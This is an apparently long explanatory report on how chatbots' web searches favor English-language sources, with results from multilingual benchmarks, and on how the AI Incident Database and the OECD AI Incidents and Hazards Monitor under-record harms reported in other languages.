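Finally, the chatbot writes an answer from some of the pages. ChatGPT cited only 13% of the pages its searches returned. But in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims were based on uncited pages from the search results.

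Those conversations were mainly in English. When a question is in another language, the chatbot also has to choose which language to search in. *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, a report by Peec AI, which sells data on AI search, found that nearly 78% of non-English prompts led to at least one English search. Overall, 43% of the background searches were in English, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that software for ranking retrieved documents also tends to rank them higher if they are in English or in the language of the question.

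An analyst who uses a chatbot for open-source research (research using publicly available material) is affected by all these choices but sees few of them. If the chatbot searched only in English, the analyst can't tell from its answer that a local newspaper reported a different death toll. More specialized tools have the same weakness. They use AI agents, which repeatedly plan a search, choose tools and read the results, so an early choice of language can affect every later step.

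Researchers have barely tested how well AI tools for collecting public information handle languages other than English. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. One group of these studies showed that language models could help collect public information, but only from English-language sources. The review also found no shared public benchmark for comparing the tools. The best evidence about news therefore comes from tests of general-purpose chatbots.

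### Two weeks of BBC news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. The researchers used the BBC's services in Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, English (for the United States and Canada) and French (for Africa). Local journalists write for these services, so the articles aren't just translations of English ones.

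Each day, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each service. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in the language of the articles. Each question had five options and asked for a specific detail, such as the time and place of a car crash. All six chatbots answered all the questions the same day, with web search on. The test produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

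| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
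| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |

Only Hindi was far behind English. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English on average, and the two best chatbots did slightly better in Arabic and Russian than in English.

However, multiple choice makes the task easier. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without answer options, and overall accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 percentage points, although that figure is based on only 25 questions. Open questions might reveal differences between languages that the main test missed.

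### Why Hindi did worse

Retrieval problems caused over 70% of the chatbots' 1,497 errors. In 39% of all errors, the chatbot failed to find enough relevant material, and in another 33%, it found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. These percentages are approximate, because three language models sorted the errors and all three agreed on just 55% of them.

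Tests with web search switched off give stronger evidence that retrieval was the problem. Without search, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 31 points in English, to about 58%, but by only 15 points in Hindi, to about 60%. Since GPT-5 was about equally accurate in both languages without search, a poor grasp of Hindi can't easily explain why search helped it about twice as much in English.

The Hindi stories may also have been harder to find in any language. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. But they still did worse in Hindi when Suzgun and colleagues compared only questions about education, so the choice of topics probably explains only part of the gap.

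One question, in Hindi, was what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave figures of 10% to 12%. GPT-5 answered 10%, citing the Indian website Sagar Sandesh. According to the researchers, the search had ranked an English source above the Hindi article, and GPT-5 accurately repeated what it found. The answer may still be correct, since the question didn't name a source and the reports may count mariners differently. But a user wouldn't learn from it that a Hindi report gave a lower figure.

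Such a substitution could do more harm in an emergency. Another question, in Arabic, was how many residents the authorities had evacuated from the flooded Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. BBC Arabic had reported about 180,000. GPT-5 put the number at about 50,000, citing a Ukrainian news site and one covering North Africa. The figure may have been lower because their articles dated from earlier in the evacuation. Because 50,000 wasn't one of the answer options, GPT-5 chose 10,000.

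A chatbot that uses only English sources can find the right answer in them and still give a wrong one. One French question was about how much land Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, had administered there from 1813. BBC Afrique had reported 2.02 hectares. Grok consulted no French source and answered 141 hectares, which Suzgun and colleagues present as an example of English sources displacing local ones. But Grok's explanation mentions a grant of five acres (2.02 hectares) in 1813, so it had found the right figure but based its answer on a larger grant.

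### How much does English explain?

The chatbots also seemed to prefer English sources. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of all citations, while Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet, had 2.2%. These figures are for individual websites, so Hindi outlets as a group may still have received more citations than English Wikipedia.

English Wikipedia was also among the three most cited sources for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, and the chatbots were about ten percentage points more accurate on those than on Hindi questions. They answered 90% of the Turkish questions correctly, even though 94% of Turkish prompts in Peec AI's data led to English searches, the highest share of any language. The Turkish results are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that English searches cause the errors. An English search can add useful information as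 long as the chatbot also finds the local report or an English article with the same details.

Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines may be less thorough in indexing pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, or may struggle with different spellings of Hindi names. They couldn't test these explanations because the companies don't reveal how their search systems work. They also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have led to more English results than a user in Delhi would get.

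The test was probably easier than finding obscure local news. The BBC's pages are prominent in search engines, and other outlets often report the same facts. The BBC restricts automated collection of its articles by AI companies, and Claude never cited it, but Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly. If only a district newspaper had reported an event, there would have been no other source.

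Answering a set question is also a different task from noticing an unknown event. Someone who asks how many people left Ksar el-Kebir already knows about the flood, but an event monitor has to discover it, which is more like answering "What happened in northern Morocco today?" The study didn't include such open requests, so its accuracy figures don't measure recall.

Chatbots are also a risky way to check rumors. When the researchers added a false detail to English questions, such as the wrong person's name, the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

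### Does searching in the local language help?

The Hindi questions were asked in Hindi, so using the local language wasn't enough. Asking from inside the country might help. To find out, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied language and location separately in *Web search in Latin America*. They used GDELT to select 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries, then put questions about them to three search engines and four language models with web search. They asked in English or the local language, with the user's location set to the United States or the country where the event took place.

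Even for local users writing in their own language, only 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. For language models, the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Only Brazil and Argentina had domestic shares above 50% on every system. Countries with more registered websites generally had higher shares, so the size of a country's web seems to matter as well as its language.

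Not all foreign outlets publish in English, though. Seven of the nine countries mainly use Spanish, so a user in Peru could get Spanish-language news from Mexico or Spain. The study recorded where the outlets came from but not whether the answers were right.

It used older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and all the chatbots in the BBC test now have stronger successors too. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 200 puzzles that require names from at least two languages. In one puzzle, the AI agent had to identify a town by finding a church named only in French sources and a person named only in Serbian ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7% correct, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worst, with 33.8%.

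In 38% of the errors that the researchers could classify, the agent searched in some of the necessary languages but not all, and in 22% it switched to the wrong ones. In only 6%, the agent stayed in the question's language or went no further than English.

Writing the question in a relevant local language raised accuracy only slightly. It made incomplete searches much less common, but the agents used the wrong languages more often. The puzzles concern obscure facts from Wikidata, a public database, so these error rates may not apply to news. No version of the puzzles was solvable in English alone, so the scores don't measure how much of the difficulty came from language.

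In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of language by keeping the questions in English and translating the documents that contained the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 64.7% of the questions correctly with the original English documents. Its accuracy fell to 48.8% when the documents were in a mixture of twelve languages, and to 42.3% when all the documents for a given question were in the same language, usually not English.

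All four models in that study lost 16 to 23 points with the best search tool. When the researchers gave three of the models the relevant documents directly, the loss shrank to 4 to 13 points. Finding foreign-language documents was therefore the larger problem, as in the BBC test, but the models also had some trouble using them.

Agents also do worse outside English on other kinds of work. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent agents on general tasks that require software tools. Their scores were 8.8 to 18.4 points lower in ten other languages than in English, and larger models didn't close the gap. Training agents to choose languages more carefully might improve search. *MARS* (2026) trains an agent to decide which language editions of Wikipedia to search, and the agent can reuse the local spellings of names it finds there.

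An agent that finds both local and English reports still has to choose between them if they disagree. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an English Wikipedia article and one on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When only the non-English article contained the answer, commercial models such as GPT-5.5 generally used it, regardless of the question's language. When the researchers changed a fact in the English article so that the two conflicted, the models tended to follow the article in the question's language.

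This suggests that GPT-5 might have answered 7% to the question about Indian mariners if its search had returned the BBC Hindi article alongside the English figure. Analysts can also run a simple check by asking the same question in English and in the local language. If the answers differ, the sources may disagree, and the originals are worth reading. Even if the answers match, the chatbot may have missed the local report both times.

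## The AI Incident Database

A harm enters the AI Incident Database only if someone finds a published report of it and submits that report. People have been able to submit reports in 133 languages since August 2022, but in March 2025 nearly all of the reports were still in English.

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database with support from the nonprofit Partnership on AI and modeled it on aviation safety databases. According to its *Database Roadmap*, the first collection, in 2019, combined lists that three people had compiled. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the database.

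### From an article to a record

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, through a form on the website. Editors then decide whether the event counts as an incident. The definition covers alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include McGregor and the lead editor. A self-driving car running a red light without hitting anyone therefore counts. Editors also collect "issues", which are harms that an AI system could cause but that haven't yet happened or been detected.

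"A report is evidence", according to the editors' guide of the AI Incident Database, while an incident number stands for the event itself. If the Guardian writes about a harmful chatbot and the BBC follows a week later, editors normally add the BBC article to the existing record, which is clustering by hand. A Spanish article likewise often adds detail to an incident that editors already knew about from English sources, so even a large number of Spanish reports wouldn't prove that editors had found many new incidents through them.

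The number of incidents in the database depends partly on how its editors choose to group events. Paeth and colleagues mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. Editors could record it as one incident or as one for each family. A popular chatbot can also make the same mistake thousands of times. For such cases, the editors proposed a category called "variants", which are events that involve the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known incident.

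### Opening the database to 133 languages

All reports in the database were in English until 11 August 2022, when *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022) announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages. McGregor and Varela argued that a system built in one country and used in another will fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that the whole world needs to learn from those failures. From then on, the software tagged each report with its original language and translated it into the languages of the website. The 133 languages include several that GDELT's original translation system left out, such as Amharic and Burmese.

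The website itself was available only in English and Spanish at first, which McGregor and Varela attributed to "expediency and caution". Translating every button and description takes time, and the project had many collaborators who knew both languages and could correct mistakes. When they tested translation between Spanish and English, the translations were understandable but awkward and inconsistent. That was good enough for finding and sharing incidents, but they didn't trust translations for the worst-served languages.

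McGregor and Varela illustrated the danger with a book by South Korea's first minister of culture. Its title literally means "that, that", an expression for something on the tip of one's tongue. Google's camera translation tool turned it into an obscene insult, probably because "that" is also slang for male genitals and the software had learned from online conversations. If the database published a translation like this, it would cause an AI incident, and they admitted they couldn't rule this out. To reduce the risk, they planned to label machine translations, link to the originals, let readers correct errors, test each language before adding it to the site, and recruit people who could deal with problems.

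It makes sense to be stricter about translations on the website than in submissions. An editor who receives a clumsy translation can look for a second source or ask a speaker of the language before publishing, whereas a reader of the website may simply believe it.

The site was also available in French by December 2022, according to *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments* (McGregor, 2022). It now has versions in at least English, French, Japanese and Spanish. On the Japanese home page in September 2026, each article was labeled as a machine translation. One was a Reuters investigation of the gas turbines that power an xAI data center. The Japanese text correctly refers to natural gas turbines at first but later calls them wind turbines several times, so regulators seem to be discussing whether wind turbines need air pollution permits.

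### Still almost all English

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzes the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on 10 March 2025. It describes the submissions as "almost exclusively from media reports in English", two and a half years after the change of policy, but doesn't give a count by language. The total includes every report from the English-only years, so the newer reports may be somewhat more varied in language. Each report has a language tag and the project publishes weekly copies of its data, so an exact count should be easy to make.

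A count of outlets shows the same pattern. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the database in May 2024, when it had 657 incidents. The Guardian was the most common source, with 143 reports, followed by the Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC. The five newest reports on the Japanese home page in September 2026 also came from English-language sources, and four of them were about events in Florida, Georgia, Mississippi and Texas. Five reports are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a change.

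The database does include incidents from other parts of the world. One record describes a woman in China who was publicly shamed for jaywalking because a camera system detected her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. McGregor and Varela used this case in their announcement, when the database had only English reports. Other records cover a Russian company's chatbot that gave racist answers and fake nude images of schoolgirls in Spain. Harms in countries where few people speak English can therefore be recorded, but mostly when the English-language press covers them.

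### Someone has to find the report and send it in

Suppose a Tamil newspaper reports that a hospital's scheduling software has been turning away patients who need urgent care. For this to reach the database, a reader has to recognize that AI played a part, know that the database exists, and fill in a form on a website that isn't in Tamil. An editor then has to work from a translation to decide whether the event fits the definition and whether it is already in the database. The 2022 policy removed a barrier near the end of this process, at the capture stage of Mengesha and colleagues' funnel, but left the earlier barriers in place.

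Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of all incidents in the database, and that submitters get no reward. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent in only one report, while a handful had sent in hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. One of these submitters said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The languages in the database therefore mainly reflect where a small group of people look for news.

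Spanish offers a rough test of this explanation. Since 2022, Spanish speakers have had a website in their own language and collaborators who could read their submissions. If translation had been the main obstacle, Spanish reports should have become common, and the database wouldn't be "almost exclusively" English. The main obstacle seems more likely to be a shortage of people who search the Spanish-language press and submit what they find.

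Editors have limited attention even for English-language news. Richards and colleagues say that only a very small fraction of incidents reported in the media reach the database. They also noticed seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, an American system that locates gunfire from sound, and suspect that this partly reflects the interests of a few editors. Automated news searches would make the database less dependent on such interests, and the project's undated roadmap lists a tool for this as in development. But if the tool searched only English-language sources, it would mostly add more English reports.

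The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works similarly. Anyone can submit an entry, someone reviews it, and most of the evidence comes from the media. It had 905 entries in May 2024. Its public data doesn't list the source outlets, but unlike the AI Incident Database, it records countries. Agarwal and Nene counted 424 entries for the United States alone (47%), 59 for the United Kingdom, 53 for China and 21 for India.

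Language can't fully explain these numbers. India has a large English-language press, yet it has fewer than half as many entries as China. Foreign journalists may be more interested in Chinese surveillance than in Indian welfare software, or China may use more AI. The two databases also share some of their gaps, since AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

### How the gap reaches research

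Other projects reuse these records, sometimes without an obvious warning about their limited coverage. Our World in Data uses them in a chart titled *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. The title is accurate if readers notice the word "reported", but "global" suggests much wider coverage than the database has. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same reports, and includes a warning that voluntary reporting affects the data. Researchers have also used the records to train and check RiskNet, a system for Chinese-language news.

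Two studies from 2026 combine the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC with the OECD's monitor, and both acknowledge the problem. It affects some conclusions more than others.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The researchers attributed 779 incidents (59%) mainly to how people or organizations had deployed or governed the system, and 196 (15%) mainly to a technical failure of the system. The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualization (316 incidents). Jiao and colleagues warn that their sources are mostly in English and that the figures don't describe the world as a whole. They didn't record countries, so they couldn't check how uneven the coverage was.

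The percentages and the ranking of harms are reliable only if coverage is representative. If chatbots make more dangerous errors in Bengali than in English, for example, a collection with few Bengali reports will understate how common technical failures are. This would also weaken the case for prioritizing some safety measures over others, to the extent that it rests on these counts.

Other conclusions need only a few well-documented cases. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of other students, all of them girls. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards that protect its users couldn't have helped them, and this would be true even if there were no other such cases. The study's main argument, that testing AI models isn't enough to keep children safe, holds up for the same reason. The stronger claim that most harm to children comes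 from deployment and not from the models would require better coverage.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Of 9,001 incidents in the three sources, 1,901 involved a company that had made the necessary filings both before and after the event. In half of these (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

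Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. One of the undisclosed cases was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

Allmendinger and colleagues note that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. This affects the overall undisclosed share of one half, which depends on the mix of incidents. Suppose the databases had also picked up 500 social system harms from local-language news, all involving companies in the study, which had disclosed the risk for 2% of them. The undisclosed share would rise from 50% to 60% (1,440 of 2,401), even though no company had changed its behavior.

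The contrast between the two types of harm is much better supported, since it also appears within individual companies. The table shows how often companies had disclosed the type of risk before the incident.

| Company | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 66% | 0% |
| Meta | 61% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 0% |
| All companies in the study | 62% | 1% |

Comparing incidents at the same company removes the effect of the databases' bias toward famous companies. It doesn't remove any bias in which of Alphabet's incidents get recorded, but that bias would have to be extreme to create a gap of 66 percentage points. The finding that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents also seems reliable, because the missing incidents are probably more obscure than the recorded ones, and companies have even less reason to tell investors about those.

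### Can examples teach without being representative?

Defenders of the database can reply that it was built to help developers anticipate failures, not to count every incident. According to Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, even well-intentioned developers fail to imagine what can go wrong, and examples help them foresee it. In one recorded incident, a traffic camera read the word "KNITTER" on a woman's shirt as a license plate, and a driver whose plate was "KN19 TER" got a fine. An engineer who reads this knows to test a camera on text on clothing, however often such mistakes happen.

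Richards and colleagues make a more ambitious version of this argument. They accept that the database can't show how common AI harms are, and instead compare similar incidents to learn why some led to apologies, investigations or new laws and others didn't. But language can affect these comparisons too. Their most detailed case, fake nude images at a high school in New Jersey, has 21 reports of how parents, police and politicians reacted. For a similar case in Spain, much of the reaction might appear only in Spanish newspapers. If nobody submits those articles, people in Spain will seem to have done less. Richards and colleagues treat a surprising lack of reaction as informative, but where the local press publishes in another language, it may only mean that nobody checked it.

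The argument from examples works for harms that are already well known. A bank that has read about a dozen voice-cloning scams in English loses little by missing the next one in Thai. But early warning depends on getting the first few examples of a new kind of harm quickly. If each report of a new harm has an independent chance p of reaching the database, it takes an average of 1/p reports for one to get through. Suppose p is 1/2 for English reports and 1/20 for Tamil ones (both figures are invented). At one report a week, the database would get its first example after an average of two weeks if the reports were in English, and nearly five months if they were in Tamil.

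Even English reports can take that long. The Japanese home page on 8 September 2026 included two older incidents. Someone had released a tampered version of the AI coding tool Cline on 17 February, and a self-driving car had killed a nesting duck in Austin, Texas, by 2 April. The first record arrived more than six months late and the second more than five, although English-language sources had covered both events at the time and no translation was needed.

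## The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, launched the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. Software searches the news and writes the records without human editors, so nobody has to submit incidents. On 5 December 2026 the monitor had about 19,660 records, some twenty times as many as the AI Incident Database had in March 2025.

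If the database is nearly all English because few people search the foreign press for it, an automated monitor should cover other languages better, provided its news feed includes them. The OECD doesn't state which languages the feed includes, but the monitor's records suggest that it now includes some besides English.

### From news feed to record

The articles come from Event Registry, a news platform created by researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Leban, Fortuna and colleagues report in *Cross-lingual detection of world events from news articles* that the platform can detect events in different languages. By 2015, it collected news in 14 languages. One of its creators, Marko Grobelnik, also co-chairs the OECD's expert group on AI incidents.

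The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure since November 2024:

1. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into events. The OECD retrieves the events with an AI-related tag, such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, works from a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.
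3. The same two models classify each article separately. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and it drops out if no article describes an incident or a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the event becomes a new record.

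The monitor's categories may have changed since this description was written. Records from late 2026 mention a category called "Beneficial Use", which isn't among the three above. It may be meant to prevent mistakes like one in May 2026, when the monitor classed a Brazilian system that had reduced motorcycle accidents as an AI incident.

About 1,000 events enter the process each day. The methodology page gives two figures for how many are classified as incidents or hazards, about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's total on the OECD's front page rose from 15,346 on 22 May 2026 to 18,935 on 10 November, or about 21 a day. After that, it rose by about 29 a day.

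The total is a poor guide to long-term trends. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, a Slovenian paper by the system's developers, Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, counted 12,883 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024, using an older method. Even at ten a day, the new method would have added more than 5,000 by May 2026, but the total had grown by only about 2,500. The OECD has been reclassifying its old records with the new method, which presumably removed or merged thousands of them.

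### Which languages enter?

The older method used English. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes over 150,000 "English articles" a day and a classifier built on RoBERTa, an English-language model. The current methodology page also gives 150,000 articles a day, but without the word "English". The OECD's launch announcement instead gave 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. Event Registry's *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights* advertises over 150,000 sources in more than 60 languages.

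These numbers would be consistent if Event Registry collected about a million articles a day, 150,000 of them in English, and the current page described a feed that is still all English. But the sentence could also be left over from the old page, or someone may have confused articles with sources. Grobelnik and colleagues mention only reputable international media, so the documents don't settle whether the feed is still all English.

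The records are more informative, because some contain traces of other languages:

- Anthropic's model Claude Mythos appears as "Claude Mutos" in a Japanese record from May 2026, and as "Mitos" in the OECD's *South Korea Holds Emergency Meetings Over AI Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). Japanese and Korean spell the name by sound, and software that converted it back into Latin letters without recognizing it could easily produce these versions.
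- A record about insider trading in China includes the Chinese slang term for the practice, in Chinese characters.
- A record about a copied dress design in Ho Chi Minh City spells the Vietnamese names with all their accents, which English-language newspapers often leave out.
- A record about shopping scams on TikTok and Instagram has the country tag "Serbia", though nothing in its summary concerns Serbia. The likeliest explanation is that the article came from a Serbian outlet.

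An English edition of a local newspaper, or a website that publishes machine translations, could have produced any one of these traces, but together they make it very likely that the monitor now processes articles in several languages. It remains unknown how many languages, and what share of the articles, this involves.

Jiao and colleagues describe the monitor's sources as predominantly English. This could be true of the collection as a whole even if the newest records are much more varied, because the collection goes back to 2014 and drew on English articles for years.

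### A recall of 90%, in English

The OECD did publish accuracy figures for the old classifier. It had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90% on 339 test examples, 245 of which described an AI incident, so it recognized about 220 of the 245.

This recall measures only how well the software recognized an incident in an English sentence that someone had already collected. A Thai article that never entered the feed couldn't be among the 245, so missing it couldn't lower the recall. The recall for all AI incidents would be the 90% multiplied by the share of incidents that reached the feed in English. If that share were 40% (an invented figure), the monitor would detect at most 36% of incidents.

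The precision figure doesn't transfer well to live news either. Incidents made up 72% of the test examples, but only 1% to 3% of the events now entering the pipeline turn out to be incidents or hazards. When real cases are that rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false records than true ones.

The current methodology page gives no accuracy figures for any language. GPT-4o may well classify Spanish or French articles about as well as English ones, since an older model did so in Cai and colleagues' study of disasters and attacks. Nobody has published such a test for AI incidents in the monitor's smaller languages.

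### Tags, votes and rankings

An event needs an AI tag before any language model evaluates it. Local stories are probably easiest to lose at this step. An article may say that "the computer" rejected a disability claim, without mentioning artificial intelligence, and so get no tag. The language models are more flexible and can infer that AI was used, but only for events that already have a tag. In November 2026 the monitor recorded a Bulgarian ombudsman's warning about automated reviews of disability decisions, with a generated explanation that the use of AI could be "reasonably inferred".

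The AI tags may also be less reliable in languages with a small Wikipedia. The OECD doesn't explain how the tagging is done, so this is a guess based on other work by Event Registry's developers. They built Wikifier, which the old method used to link words in a text to Wikipedia concepts, and the AI tags may come from something similar.

It's also unclear whether one article is enough to create an event. According to the methodology page, an AI event contains multiple articles, but a note on the front page allows for records with only one. If Event Registry requires several, a harm that only one district newspaper reported would never become an event. Foreign coverage usually won't supply a second article, since Steinberger and colleagues found that most news stories in the Europe Media Monitor have no counterpart in another language.

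The vote among articles can misclassify an event that enters the monitor. Suppose two Bulgarian newspapers report that people have lost their disability payments, and five foreign outlets cover only the political argument over what might happen next. The event is classified as a hazard by five votes to two, and anyone who filters the data for actual harm will miss it.

The monitor used to take each headline and summary from the outlet with the highest Alexa traffic rank, a measure of a website's popularity (Ledford, 2025, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*). This favored outlets with an international audience, many of which publish in English. The OECD has improved the method by ranking outlets within their own countries, so the most popular newspaper in Bulgaria can now count as much as the most popular one in the United States.

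However, this ranking only determines which three articles supply the summary and details, so it can't bring back an event that the earlier steps rejected. It also favors national outlets over regional ones, which in a multilingual country usually means favoring the languages of the biggest outlets. Traffic may also affect which events are included, because the monitor used the Alexa traffic rank to identify reputable outlets, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

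The choice of articles affects searches by country. When Grobelnik and colleagues searched the old version for Slovenia, they found two records. One was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions, and it was tagged Slovenian because an article had mentioned that the company used more electricity than Slovenia does. A researcher counting tags would have recorded two Slovenian incidents instead of one.

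### A story that reaches English after ten days

The software runs daily on events one to four days old and adds new articles to an event for four days. This gives the media time to report and Event Registry time to group the articles. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This does little damage when coverage peaks within a few days, but it matters more when media in another language take longer to report the story.

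Suppose that on 3 March several Hungarian newspapers report that an automated system has wrongly cut off heating subsidies for hundreds of families, and that English-language outlets first report it on 13 March. The outcomes below are inferences from the monitor's published design.

| What happens to the Hungarian articles | First record appears | Result once the English articles arrive |
|---|---|---|
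| They enter, and the software later merges the two events | 4–7 March | One record |
| They enter, but the software doesn't merge the events | 4–7 March | Two records of the same harm |
| They don't enter, because the language or the AI tag is missing | 14–17 March | One record, ten days late |

The English articles arrive six days after the window for the Hungarian event has closed, so only the merging step can connect them to it. The monitor's summaries are all in English, so this step doesn't have to match a Hungarian text with an English one. But it can fail even in easy cases. On 4 December 2026 the monitor published two records of the same fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000 after investors began to fear that AI could break its encryption. Both records had the same date and country tag. Two summaries of the Hungarian case would probably be harder to match, since the facts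 could change a lot in ten days.

For early warning, a duplicate is much less harmful than a late record. Someone who follows the monitor could still have learned of the Hungarian case by 7 March. If the Hungarian articles never entered the monitor, that person would learn of it ten days later. The record's date would not show the delay, which could be found only by searching the Hungarian press. A longer window would reduce duplicates but would not shorten the ten-day delay.

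Duplicates can also hide a language coverage gap. If the monitor missed half of all Hungarian incidents but recorded each of the others twice, its count for Hungary would still be correct. Jiao and colleagues warn that all three AI incident trackers they used may record related events separately, so the totals count reported incidents rather than distinct failures.

### Where the recorded events happen

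The OECD's analysis of the data has focused on subject matter. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the records into 14 themes and tracks which gain or lose media attention. Users can filter the monitor by country, and each record on the front page has a country tag unless it concerns a region such as the European Union. The table counts the tags on 55 records from the front page on 22 May, 10 November and 5 December 2026.

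| Country tag | All records | Labeled as incidents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 4 |
| South Korea | 6 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 1 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Australia | 3 | 3 |
| Spain | 3 | 2 |
| Thirteen other places | 16 | 10 |
| No country | 3 | 2 |

The United States accounts for 27% of these records, compared with 47% of the entries in the AIAAIC Repository in 2024. It accounts for only 4 of the 28 actual incidents. Most of the American records are hazards, such as Bill Gates's warning to Congress about jobs and cyberattacks. The South Korean records mostly describe specific events, including students who cheated in exams with smart glasses and an official who uploaded photos of 189 people to ChatGPT.

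This sample is too small to establish the monitor's overall distribution, and country tags don't identify the language of the sources. Still, a monitor that relied on the international English-language press seems unlikely to find so many minor stories from South Korea, or a WhatsApp scam in the Turkish province of Kocaeli.

None of the 55 records is from Africa. Language can't easily explain this, since Nigeria and Kenya have large English-language newspapers that even an English-only monitor could process. More plausible reasons are that AI is used less in Africa, that the press there reports on it less, or that Event Registry includes few African outlets.

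Editorial attention also skews the data within a single country. Ledford found 600 records from January 2023 to August 2024 about workers in the United States. They were concentrated in arts and entertainment, when strikes in Hollywood had put AI in the headlines. Warehouse workers may have had as much reason to worry, but they got less coverage.

### Submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions

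The OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents* that the media probably report only a small subset of incidents. It therefore plans to accept submissions from the public and to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, such as data protection agencies.

The OECD was already planning open submissions in 2024, and its methodology page still lists them as in development. Perset and colleagues set out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, and want people to be able to add to existing records as well as create new ones. The criteria are also meant to suit reports that companies must file by law.

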